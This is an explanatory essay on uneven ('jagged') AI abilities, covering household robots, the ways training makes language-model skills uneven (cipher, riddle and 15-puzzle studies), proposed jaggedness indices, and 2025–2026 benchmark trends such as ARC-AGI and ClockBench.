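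People can also help a robot through the instructions they give it. When Physical Intelligence asked π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. One of the researchers says in an article on BusinessGhana that, in an early version of the experiment, half an hour spent rewording the explanation raised the success rate from 5% to 95%. The higher figure therefore reflects the person's help as well as the robot's ability.

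Robots for sale also rely on people. 1X offers its NEO home robot for $20,000, and buyers can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Robots need the least help where the job hardly varies. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Based on interviews with roboticists, they also estimate that warehouse picking robots are more than 99% reliable. Those robots handle thousands of kinds of objects, but in a space that engineers can arrange around them.

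### Walking and running

Robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry the real test, and DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes folding one towel as trickier for robots than a backflip. Sprints and boxing matches are also staged, so they don't show how often a robot would fall on the stairs in someone's home. Rivière and Denain mention a tougher feat, in which a humanoid made by Unitree walked through snow at −47°C for several hours.

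Simulation is a large part of the reason. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and movement that was trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, with varied physical conditions, and then worked on real robots. A simulated fall does no damage, and a program can detect it. Mathematics and programming have the same advantage. It is much harder to simulate how a crumpled duvet will behave when a robot pulls one corner.

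Walking has been easier to automate than folding towels, which fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands like ours, and cloth is a human invention. If the age of a skill decided how hard it was to automate, walking should have been the harder problem.

### What self-driving cars add

Driving also depends on perception and movement, and machines now do it as a public service after years of development. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* notes that Waymo began testing its cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers. Rivière and Denain describe their deployment as widespread, but add that autonomous vehicles and robots still work within geographical limits and sometimes under human monitoring.

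Narayanan warns that people who trust the paradox take "false comfort" in the difficulty of robotics and put off preparing for its effects, although a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in computer vision. He also thinks that new technology spreads slowly enough to leave time to respond.

Self-driving cars are an imperfect guide to household robots. Driving involves steering, accelerating and braking, mainly to avoid touching anything, whereas housework requires handling objects. Ordinary driving also produces recordings of what the driver saw and did, without anyone having to operate a special machine. But a badly folded towel hurts nobody, so a home robot can go on sale for simple chores long before it is as dependable as a self-driving car must be.

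### A shortage of data or a deeper difficulty?

Physical Intelligence interprets the paradox as "a statement about the challenges of data sparsity". People can't program physical skills because they don't consciously know how they perform them, but a model can learn those skills from enough examples.

The best evidence for this view is a comparison Figure ran alongside its home test. It trained a second model with the same design and the same data for the three chores, but without Index. That model succeeded in 9% of trials (Fox reports 8%), compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. Each chore made up at most 1.9% of Index, so the gain came largely from recordings of people doing other things.

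But the second model started from random numbers, so Figure's result doesn't show how much Index adds to ordinary pretraining on text and pictures. Physical Intelligence came closer to testing what earlier robot training adds to such pretraining, using the Robot Olympics. A standard vision-language model, given the same new data but no earlier training on robots, didn't complete a single task. Pretraining on text and pictures evidently wasn't enough without earlier training on movement.

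Better hardware mattered less than Holson had expected. He had picked tasks he thought would need a sense of touch or hands with many fingers, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras and simple pincers. "I was wrong on all those counts," he wrote, as quoted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Hardware still set some limits, since the gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

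Moravec thought that people badly underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that can see and act reliably in the physical world. The strongest support for this view is how much data robots now need. A one-year-old has been awake for roughly 4,000 hours. At the rate Fox reports, Index takes in that much experience in about two hours, yet a robot trained on it still leaves toys on the floor in most attempts. Zador would rightly object that the child also starts with what evolution has stored in the genome, but this is close to what Moravec meant.

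The two readings therefore give similar accounts of much of the past but different predictions about new chores. If data is the main obstacle, each new chore should need less training than the last. If the difficulty goes deeper, companies will have to keep collecting data chore by chore, and reliability will stall when conditions change.

So far the trend favours data. Helix 2.5 needed half as much chore-specific data as its predecessor to reach a similar success rate, and it did so in homes that were new to it. π0.7 had no examples of folding with a pair of heavy industrial arms, yet it folded shirts with them as well as expert human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. Figure also found that its model's errors in predicting the next movement fell smoothly with each doubling of Index data, though better predictions don't guarantee that a robot will complete a chore.

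The evidence is weakest for entirely new tasks. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain found no robot that could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations, and they called transferring skills to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck. In April, π0.7 came closer with the air fryer, but it did not finish the task without a coach.

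## How does training make a language model uneven?

Training makes a language model uneven because it gives the model far more practice at some tasks than at others, and the amount of practice has little to do with how easy a task is for people. Pretraining favours common answers and famous questions. Reinforcement learning improves performance most on tasks where a program can check the result. The way text and images are converted into model input also makes some details harder to use. Most experiments that isolate these causes used older or very small models, so they show that each cause can produce uneven skills, but not how much it matters in the models of late 2026.

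### Common answers

Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people are likely to write. This should make a task easier when the right answer is common text, even if the task doesn't depend on how common the text is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. The same method decodes any shift, but a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2, because people often use it online to hide spoilers. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, if they don't come, so be it." When the shift was 2, it decoded the same message as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it."

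The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and changed only the hidden sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% of sentences with unlikely words in scrambled order. Other tasks showed the same effect. GPT-4 could reverse a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. In one example it correctly counted 30 letters, but it also answered 30 when there were 29, and 29 appears less often in text than 30.

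McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is. Suppose the right sentence fits the code nine times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 20 times as common. The wrong sentence then scores higher, by 20 to 9. If the model could decode perfectly, every wrong sentence would have a fit of zero, and how common it is wouldn't matter. The bias toward common answers should therefore shrink as a model gets better at a task.

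That is roughly what happened with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning...* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five simple tasks, but did worse on the rare versions when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words began with the letter "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

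Although o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, which is the rarer task. Accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

The effect on simple text tasks is probably small now, since GPT-6.2 Astra answers nearly all the symbolic questions in Humanity's First Exam correctly. But the exam didn't compare common answers with rare ones, so the bias could remain on harder tasks, as it did in o1.

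### Famous questions

A model can also go wrong because it has seen a question too often. An old riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", which removes the trick. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

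| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

To test whether memory was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is a correlation, but differences in difficulty don't easily explain it, because a model should do better on both versions of an easier riddle.

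All nine models ran without test-time reasoning, so the result doesn't show how they perform with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% of all the questions right and usually noticed that the trick was gone, while each of the others looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, did ask models to reason step by step. It tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants, each with a different answer from the original. The best models were close to perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they repeated the original puzzle's solution. More structured prompts helped but didn't close the gap.

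Newer models still made some mistakes of this kind on Humanity's First Exam. These mistakes have the same cause as the cipher errors. In the training text, the cowboy's story nearly always ends with the horse, so one changed word has to outweigh many copies of the original.

### Letters and images

Before text reaches a language model, software divides it into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the model may receive a common word as a single number rather than as a series of letters. This is a popular explanation for why models used to miscount the letters in a word.

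Tokenization can't be the whole explanation for errors in counting letters, because models learn how their tokens are spelled. When McCoy and colleagues asked for the spelling of 1,000 single-token words, GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right and GPT-4 got 99.9%. Both models therefore had the information they needed to count letters, but counting also requires retrieving and using that information, which is a separate skill.

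The form of an input can affect a network's accuracy even when the information stays the same. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, showed this with a very small network that had to classify a total as low, middling or high. In one version, each possible total had its own input. In the other, the network received the total as a fraction. Both versions contained the same information, and nothing else differed. Out of 24,435 cases, the network misclassified 0, 0 and 2 in three runs of the first version, and 317, 121 and 10 in three runs of the second. A possible reason, which Tsiokos didn't test, is that fractions require the network to draw a sharp line between nearly equal numbers.

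For images, the evidence is less direct. Models commonly divide a picture into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, which may blur small details or the exact place where one object covers another. This would explain why extra reasoning helps so little with the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, since reasoning can't recover a detail the model never received. But a model might receive the detail and fail to use it, as with spelling, and the exam's scores don't show which happens.

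The weakness is easy to find outside benchmarks. The screenwriter John August (2026) spent several hours giving jigsaw puzzles to leading models in July 2026 and found them "shockingly bad" at a task any child could do, though he didn't know why.

### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only on tasks whose answers a program can check. Karpathy argued in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability* that this limit drives the jagged frontier. He wrote that to practise a task well, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Creative work, strategy and tasks that depend on common sense mostly don't, so models have to improve at them through imitation or through skills that happen to carry over from other tasks. He compared this with older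 software, which easily automated whatever a programmer could specify.

How much carries over is therefore central to his argument. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. Some copies were scored by checking their answers, and others by a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like a response. The conversation score is how often a judging model preferred a copy's answers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

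| Prompts and reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths, checked answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Practice on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also improved conversation, but less than half as much as practice on conversation did. This fits Karpathy's account of why some skills lag.

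The last row is harder to reconcile with it, because the model that practised only conversation, with no checked answers, did almost as well at mathematics as the one that practised mathematics. Checked answers helped noticeably only on the hardest problems, such as a set of recent contest problems on which the mathematics model scored 14.3% and the conversation model 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise good reasoning.

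Each training run took about three hours, so the results may not hold for frontier models, which get far more of this training. The conversation test also somewhat favours the reward model, because both measure what people are likely to prefer.

Most other tests show some transfer, but it is uneven. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on algorithmic puzzles raised scores by 29.1% in algebra and 22.3% in geometry. Algebra and geometry also have checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that the skills transfer to strategy or common sense. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models that were strong at mathematics. Only some of them also improved on other kinds of task.

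Checkability also can't explain every weak spot. The number of mugs in a picture is as easy to check as a sum, yet counting objects is one of the most common sources of error in late 2026. A developer still has to build the practice tasks and decide how much to train the model on them. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that checkable fields "attract environments and signal". But a field can be checkable without attracting much of either.

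### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

A frontier model's mistakes are hard to trace back to its training because nobody outside the company knows exactly what it trained on. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* by training a small model from scratch on a single task.

The task was the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 tokens of each sentence describe the starting board, each later token identifies the next tile to move, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next token in those solutions, just as a language model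 learns to predict text.

On 3,000 random boards it hadn't seen, it gave the same solution as the program 2,996 times, found a different solution twice and failed twice. Memorization can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave it a board one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

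The cause was training on random boards, which are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Two boards are one move away, so the chance that a million random boards included either of them is about one in five million.

The model had still seen the final move a million times, because every solution ends with it. But the move always followed a long series of others, and almost certainly never came first in a puzzle. A person who can finish a puzzle can also solve one that has only the last step left, but the model's skill was tied to the kind of sequence in which it had learned the move.

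An ordinary test also did not reveal the failure. Bhatia's 3,000 test boards came from the same random process as the training boards, so the model scored 99.9%. To find the failure, someone had to think of testing the model on an easy board.

This clearly demonstrates that next-token training can produce a jagged profile even without bad data, human wording or a hidden input. It doesn't show that the same thing causes the mistakes of frontier models, which train on far more varied material and also on their own attempts. The car wash question may be a similar case, though. Plenty of text compares walking with driving over short distances, but very little of it mentions that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

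### Two attempts at a theory

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn the idea of uneven practice into mathematics. Each training step changes the model's numbers in a direction that reduces its errors, and some abilities benefit from that direction more than others. Let $E_i(t)$ be ability *i*'s share of the benefit at step *t*, so that the shares of all abilities add up to 1. Let $W_i$ be that share added up over the whole of training, with larger steps counting for more, and let $G_i$ be how much the ability improves. Shu and Wei define jaggedness as the variance of the improvements:

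$$J = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(G_i - \bar{G}\right)^2$$

Here *m* is the number of abilities and $\bar{G}$ is their average improvement.

The main theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly, that no training step makes any ability worse, and that the improvement from a given amount of training lies between a lower limit α and an upper limit β. It states that if training concentrates on a few abilities, jaggedness is at least α² times the variance of the $W_i$, apart from a small error term.

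The proof shows that each ability improves by at least $\alpha W_i$, then wrongly uses this as a lower limit on how much the improvements differ. Suppose one ability gets 1 unit of training and improves by 2 per unit, while another gets 2 units and improves by 1 per unit. Both improve by 2, so jaggedness is zero. With $\alpha = 1$, the theorem gives a jaggedness of at least 0.25, and the error term is too small to account for the difference if the steps are small enough.

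The theorem holds approximately if every ability responds equally to training, but then it shows little more than that abilities improve more when they get more training.

Shu and Wei also show that, with a fixed amount of training, giving more of it to one ability lowers the improvement their theory can guarantee for the others, unless the abilities overlap. They measure overlap by whether the changes that improve one ability also improve another. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, practice in mathematics improved coding, which looks like a large overlap of this kind.

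The paper contains no experiments, but it makes testable predictions, such as that a larger model with the same narrow training goal will improve overall but stay uneven. Testing these predictions would first require a list of abilities and a way to measure each, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that there is no single correct list.

Tsiokos, by contrast, offered no general theorem but ran experiments on networks with about 40,000 adjustable numbers. The networks played a game with known rules. In each round, a network reads four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. A high total in the first slot turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next round, which the network has to predict. To predict well, it must add up the weights in the first slot and keep track of whether the switch is on.

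Training improved only what the prediction needed. After training, a simple classifier could read the first slot's total from the network's internal numbers for 97% to 98% of boards. For the other four slots, the classifier's accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after.

The average error was tiny, but in some sequences that Tsiokos constructed, the prediction was as far off as if the network had the switch reversed. In a related set of runs, 433 of the 473 boards that the networks got wrong had totals close to a cutoff between categories, although such boards make up less than 4% of all boards.

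Further experiments changed one thing at a time. Some networks had learned to output the totals but didn't use them in their predictions. Connecting that output to the predictions cut the number of misread boards in three runs from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. In another experiment, a network that could add perfectly lost much of this ability after a single training step aimed only at prediction, getting 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences right in three runs. Smaller steps did much less damage, and preventing the prediction training from changing the part that added up the totals avoided the damage completely.

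Bhatia's 15-puzzle model failed where it had no suitable examples, but several of Tsiokos's comparisons used identical training data and still produced very different numbers of errors. A network can fail to use a fact it has learned, or lose a skill it once had. Tsiokos couldn't explain every failure and leaves open whether the same happens in larger systems.

### What more data or scale would fix

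More data helps only if it includes the kind of examples the model lacks. Bhatia would need about five trillion randomly sampled boards to expect even one that starts a single move from the solution. Deliberately adding a few thousand easy boards would probably work much better, but someone first has to notice that they are missing.

Training on more of the same text could make models worse at altered versions of famous questions, because they were more likely to get a riddle's altered version wrong if it was one of the riddles they had memorised best. Training on altered puzzles, or giving the model time to reread the question, is more promising.

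Scale should keep weakening models' bias toward common answers by making them more certain of the right one, but the bias won't disappear on tasks that remain difficult. For exact procedures such as decoding, McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run a program, so that the result of that step doesn't depend on probability.

When a model misses a detail in an image, the remedy depends on where the detail was lost. If the encoding discarded it, more training in reasoning can't recover it, and developers would need a finer encoding or a way for the model to zoom in. If the model received the detail but didn't use it, more training may be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra's large lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on the visual families in Humanity's First Exam suggests that much of this weakness is not a fixed limit of current methods.

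Yin and colleagues' conversation scores are the clearest case for changing the training method. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, scored 30.3% on conversation, about the same as the models trained on 5,000 questions with checked answers, although it had trained on 46 times as many. Training on conversation with a reward model instead raised the score to 61.2%.

Fixing one weakness in a model doesn't always fix related ones. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey earlier research in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and trace many errors to a combination of the training data, the goal of predicting the next token and the design of the network. They note that biases developers have reduced in one setting often return in another. A developer who adds easy 15-puzzle boards to the training data will get a model that can solve them, but may have to do the same for the next puzzle.

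## Are the profiles becoming smoother?

AI models have improved quickly on several tests that people find easy, so some of the deepest gaps in their profiles are closing. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. It is less clear whether the profile as a whole is getting smoother, because that depends on which tasks researchers count, which people they compare the models with and how they define unevenness. Models' accuracy has also improved faster than their consistency from one attempt to the next.

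### The jaggedness index

In January 2026, Morris and colleagues proposed a single number for how far a model's strengths and weaknesses depart from the human pattern. They first convert the model's score on each task *i* into standard deviations from the human average:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's score, $\mu_i$ is the average human score, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of human scores, which measures how much people vary. They then clip the results, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. This stops one extreme result from dominating. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values $z'_i$ across all *N* tasks:

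$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

A model that is equally far above people on every task, or equally far below them, has an index of 0. The highest possible value is 3.

Their worked example compares two Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-problem exam for strong US high school math students, and ARC-AGI-1 is an early set of Chollet's visual puzzles. The brackets give each score in standard deviations from the human average.

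| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (1.99) | 14.25 (2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50, and for Gemini 3 Pro it is (2.29 − 0.47) / 2, or 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests, and its profile was smoother because it gained much more on the puzzles.

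Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The index also fell partly because the maths score had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed fewer than two of the 15 maths problems, so even a perfect score would have raised its maths value only from 1.99 to 2.50. Any gain of more than 12 percentage points on the puzzles was therefore bound to lower the index.

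A model that answered everything correctly would not get an index of zero either. Its values would be 2.50 for maths and 1.57 for the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.47. A model that solved every puzzle but missed three maths problems would get 0.04 and look much smoother, although it would be strictly worse.

Clipping causes a different problem on tests that leave more room above the human average. Suppose a model scores 4 standard deviations above the human average on one task and 40 above it on another. Both values are clipped to 3, so the index is zero. As models pass 3 standard deviations on more tasks, the index will move toward zero whether or not their abilities are evening out.

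Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above the mean). Ignoring the height of the peaks does little harm if the aim is to find weaknesses that people don't have. But Morris and colleagues also want measures of jaggedness to give early warning of sudden strengths, such as skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and clipping would hide any growth beyond the limit.

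### Which people and which tasks

The worked example uses two different groups of people. The maths scores come from students who take a selective exam, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle scores come from a more general sample. Most adults would solve few AIME problems, so compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in maths. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro. It would still fall, but the newer model would look considerably more jagged than it does in the worked example.

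The index also depends on how much people vary. It is least sensitive to changes in a model's score on easy tasks where people vary little, which are the tasks where a failure is most surprising. If people average 98% on a task with a standard deviation of two points, any model that scores below 92% is more than three standard deviations behind and gets −3. A model could therefore improve from 0% to 91% without changing the index.

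The choice of tasks is just as open. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of list: mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, and the jobs people use AI for. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that GLUE, an early collection of language tests, gives each task equal weight, although an organisation may use a model mostly for one or two of them. The paper recommends weighting tasks by how often people need them and reporting the spread across tasks as well as the average. With such weights, a new model could be smoother than its predecessor for a law firm but more uneven for a hospital.

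### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) evaluates models on ten abilities, a much broader list than the two tests in DeepMind's example. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived from more than a century of research on human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a model that scores 100 matches a well-educated adult in all ten.

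| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 improved on seven of the ten abilities, and the number of zeros fell from four to one. The remaining zero was for storing long-term memories, which means learning and retaining things from recent experience, such as a user's correction or the plot of a film.

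Whether the profile became smoother between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on how unevenness is measured. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1 points. Divided by the average score, it fell from 0.99 to 0.55, because the average had doubled. Divided by the average shortfall from 10 points, it rose from 0.37 to 0.73, because the points GPT-5 lacked were concentrated in fewer abilities. A user who cares about what a model can do would therefore call GPT-5 more even than GPT-4, while a user who cares about where it fails could reasonably call it less even.

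*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores another way to combine such scores, with an adjustable exponent *p*. If $a_i$ is the share of full marks for ability *i*, a general average of this kind is

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} a_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values penalise weak abilities more heavily. With *p* = 0.5, GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 15%, while GPT-5's drops only from 57% to 49%. As *p* approaches zero, so does the overall score of any model with a zero on one ability, including GPT-5, which has a zero on memory.

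The case for a penalty is that a severe deficit in one ability usually impairs the rest of a person's functioning. This is less certain for software, since a program can sometimes work around a weakness, for example by saving notes in a file.

The framework also leaves out movement and touch, where Moravec's original paradox is still strongest. It caps each ability at 10 points, so it doesn't measure strengths beyond those of a well-educated adult. An AI that proved famous conjectures could get the same full marks in mathematics as one that did well in a calculus course.

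These scores are from October 2025, and models have since improved a lot in at least two of the areas where GPT-5 was incomplete, vision and reasoning about new problems.

### Three tests that people find easy

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, successors to the puzzles in DeepMind's example, are designed to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar task. ClockBench tests how well models read analogue clocks.

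| Test | First score | Intermediate score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 85% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| ClockBench | 13.3% (best model, September 2025) | 50.6% (GPT-5.4 High, April 2026) | 66.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol Max, September 2026) |

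In 18 months, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles went from nearly impossible for AI to nearly solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reports the first score, and The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports the intermediate one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the latest score from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all of the benchmark's environments. Mowshowitz reported Claude Fable 5.2's score only eight months later, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

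AI models have been slower to improve at reading analogue clocks. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that when Alek Safar launched ClockBench with 180 clock faces, five people read 89.1% of them correctly. The typical human error was three minutes, while the best model's was an hour. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) takes its April figure from Stanford's AI Index. In September 2026, the leading model still scored 24 points below the human score, which was then 90.7%. The benchmark has expanded since its launch, so its first and latest scores are not strictly comparable.

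General ability at first helped little on ClockBench. On an older leaderboard, on the benchmark's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, but GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Pro, which do more reasoning, both scored 11.1%. Alibaba's ordinary Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4%, and its "Thinking" version scored 14.4%. This is a more extreme case of the pattern in Humanity's First Exam, where extra reasoning did little for questions about pictures.

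The choice of clock test also affects the apparent trend. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o scored 54.8% on an earlier set of dashboard tasks, which included clocks and gauges, a year before the best model scored 13.3% on ClockBench. Plotting the two scores as one line would make it look as if AI had become much worse at reading dials.

Illingworth suggests that the gap narrowed because clock faces have right answers and developers can generate as many labelled examples as they like. If developers did train models on clocks, the improvement is weak evidence that weaknesses nobody has measured are disappearing too.

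Some evidence suggests a wider improvement in vision. OpenAI's flagship gained 16 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the visual families of Humanity's First Exam, which Google published only after both models existed. ClockBench keeps its full set of clocks private, so models can't simply have memorised those answers either.

A table of the best scores also makes AI look smoother than any one model is. GPT-5.6 Sol Max leads at reading clocks, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score here on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.6 came last in the AI Index's clock-reading results. A company can get the combined profile by sending each job to a different model, but someone who uses a single chatbot can't.

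### One model with two ARC-AGI-3 scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, the first by any model.

The adaptation changed the software around the model, not the games. In an interactive test, that software shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. It can also determine how much of the earlier play the model can see when it chooses its next move. Small differences in this software can matter a lot over a long game. A model that loses track of what it has tried may repeat useless moves, even if it can work out the rules.

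The 30-point difference therefore has two possible explanations. The standard setup may have held the model back with an awkward format, in which case 100% is closer to its real ability. Or the adapted setup may have handled part of the task for the model, for example by organising its record of the game, in which case the higher score is partly due to the software. We can't tell which is right from the two scores alone.

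Morris and colleagues distinguish between measuring a model and measuring a whole system, including its tools and interface. The standard setup is better for tracking change over time because it stays the same for every model. In that setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. The adapted result is more relevant to someone judging what AI can do in practice, since companies also adapt the software around their models before they sell them.

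Both scores are far above the earlier one of less than 1%, so the gap has shrunk under either setup, though whether any gap remains depends on which setup is used.

### Do new tests simply replace the old ones?

A sceptic can accept all these gains and still doubt that the profiles are becoming smoother. On this view, the well-known failures change, but the amount of failure stays about the same. Whenever models master one easy test, researchers build another from the tasks models still get wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now take only months to master tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years.

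Low scores on new tests can't show whether the profiles are becoming smoother, because the designers can choose questions that models fail. Suppose there are 10,000 easy tasks, and that models fail 1,000 of them in one year, 100 the next and 10 the year after. A researcher who builds a new test each year from only the failed tasks will report a score near zero every time, just as they would if models kept failing 1,000 tasks.

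The effort it takes researchers to find failures is more informative. The first scores were 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 13.3% on ClockBench. By contrast, Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from questions that models had missed, yet the best models answered nearly all of them correctly when the exam came out.

Most of those models were newer than the questions, but even GPT-5.5, which the researchers had used to choose the questions, did well. Many of the remaining mistakes are small. For questions that take a person about a minute, the reply to the sceptic seems right: the remaining failures are rarer and subtler than before.

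They may not be rare everywhere. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared only a few months before the exam's questions were written, showed that models failed almost completely at games people could solve. A model may do very well on short questions and still have large gaps on tasks where it has to explore, remember and adjust. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 turned out to be mostly temporary, but few people could have found it by asking one-minute questions.

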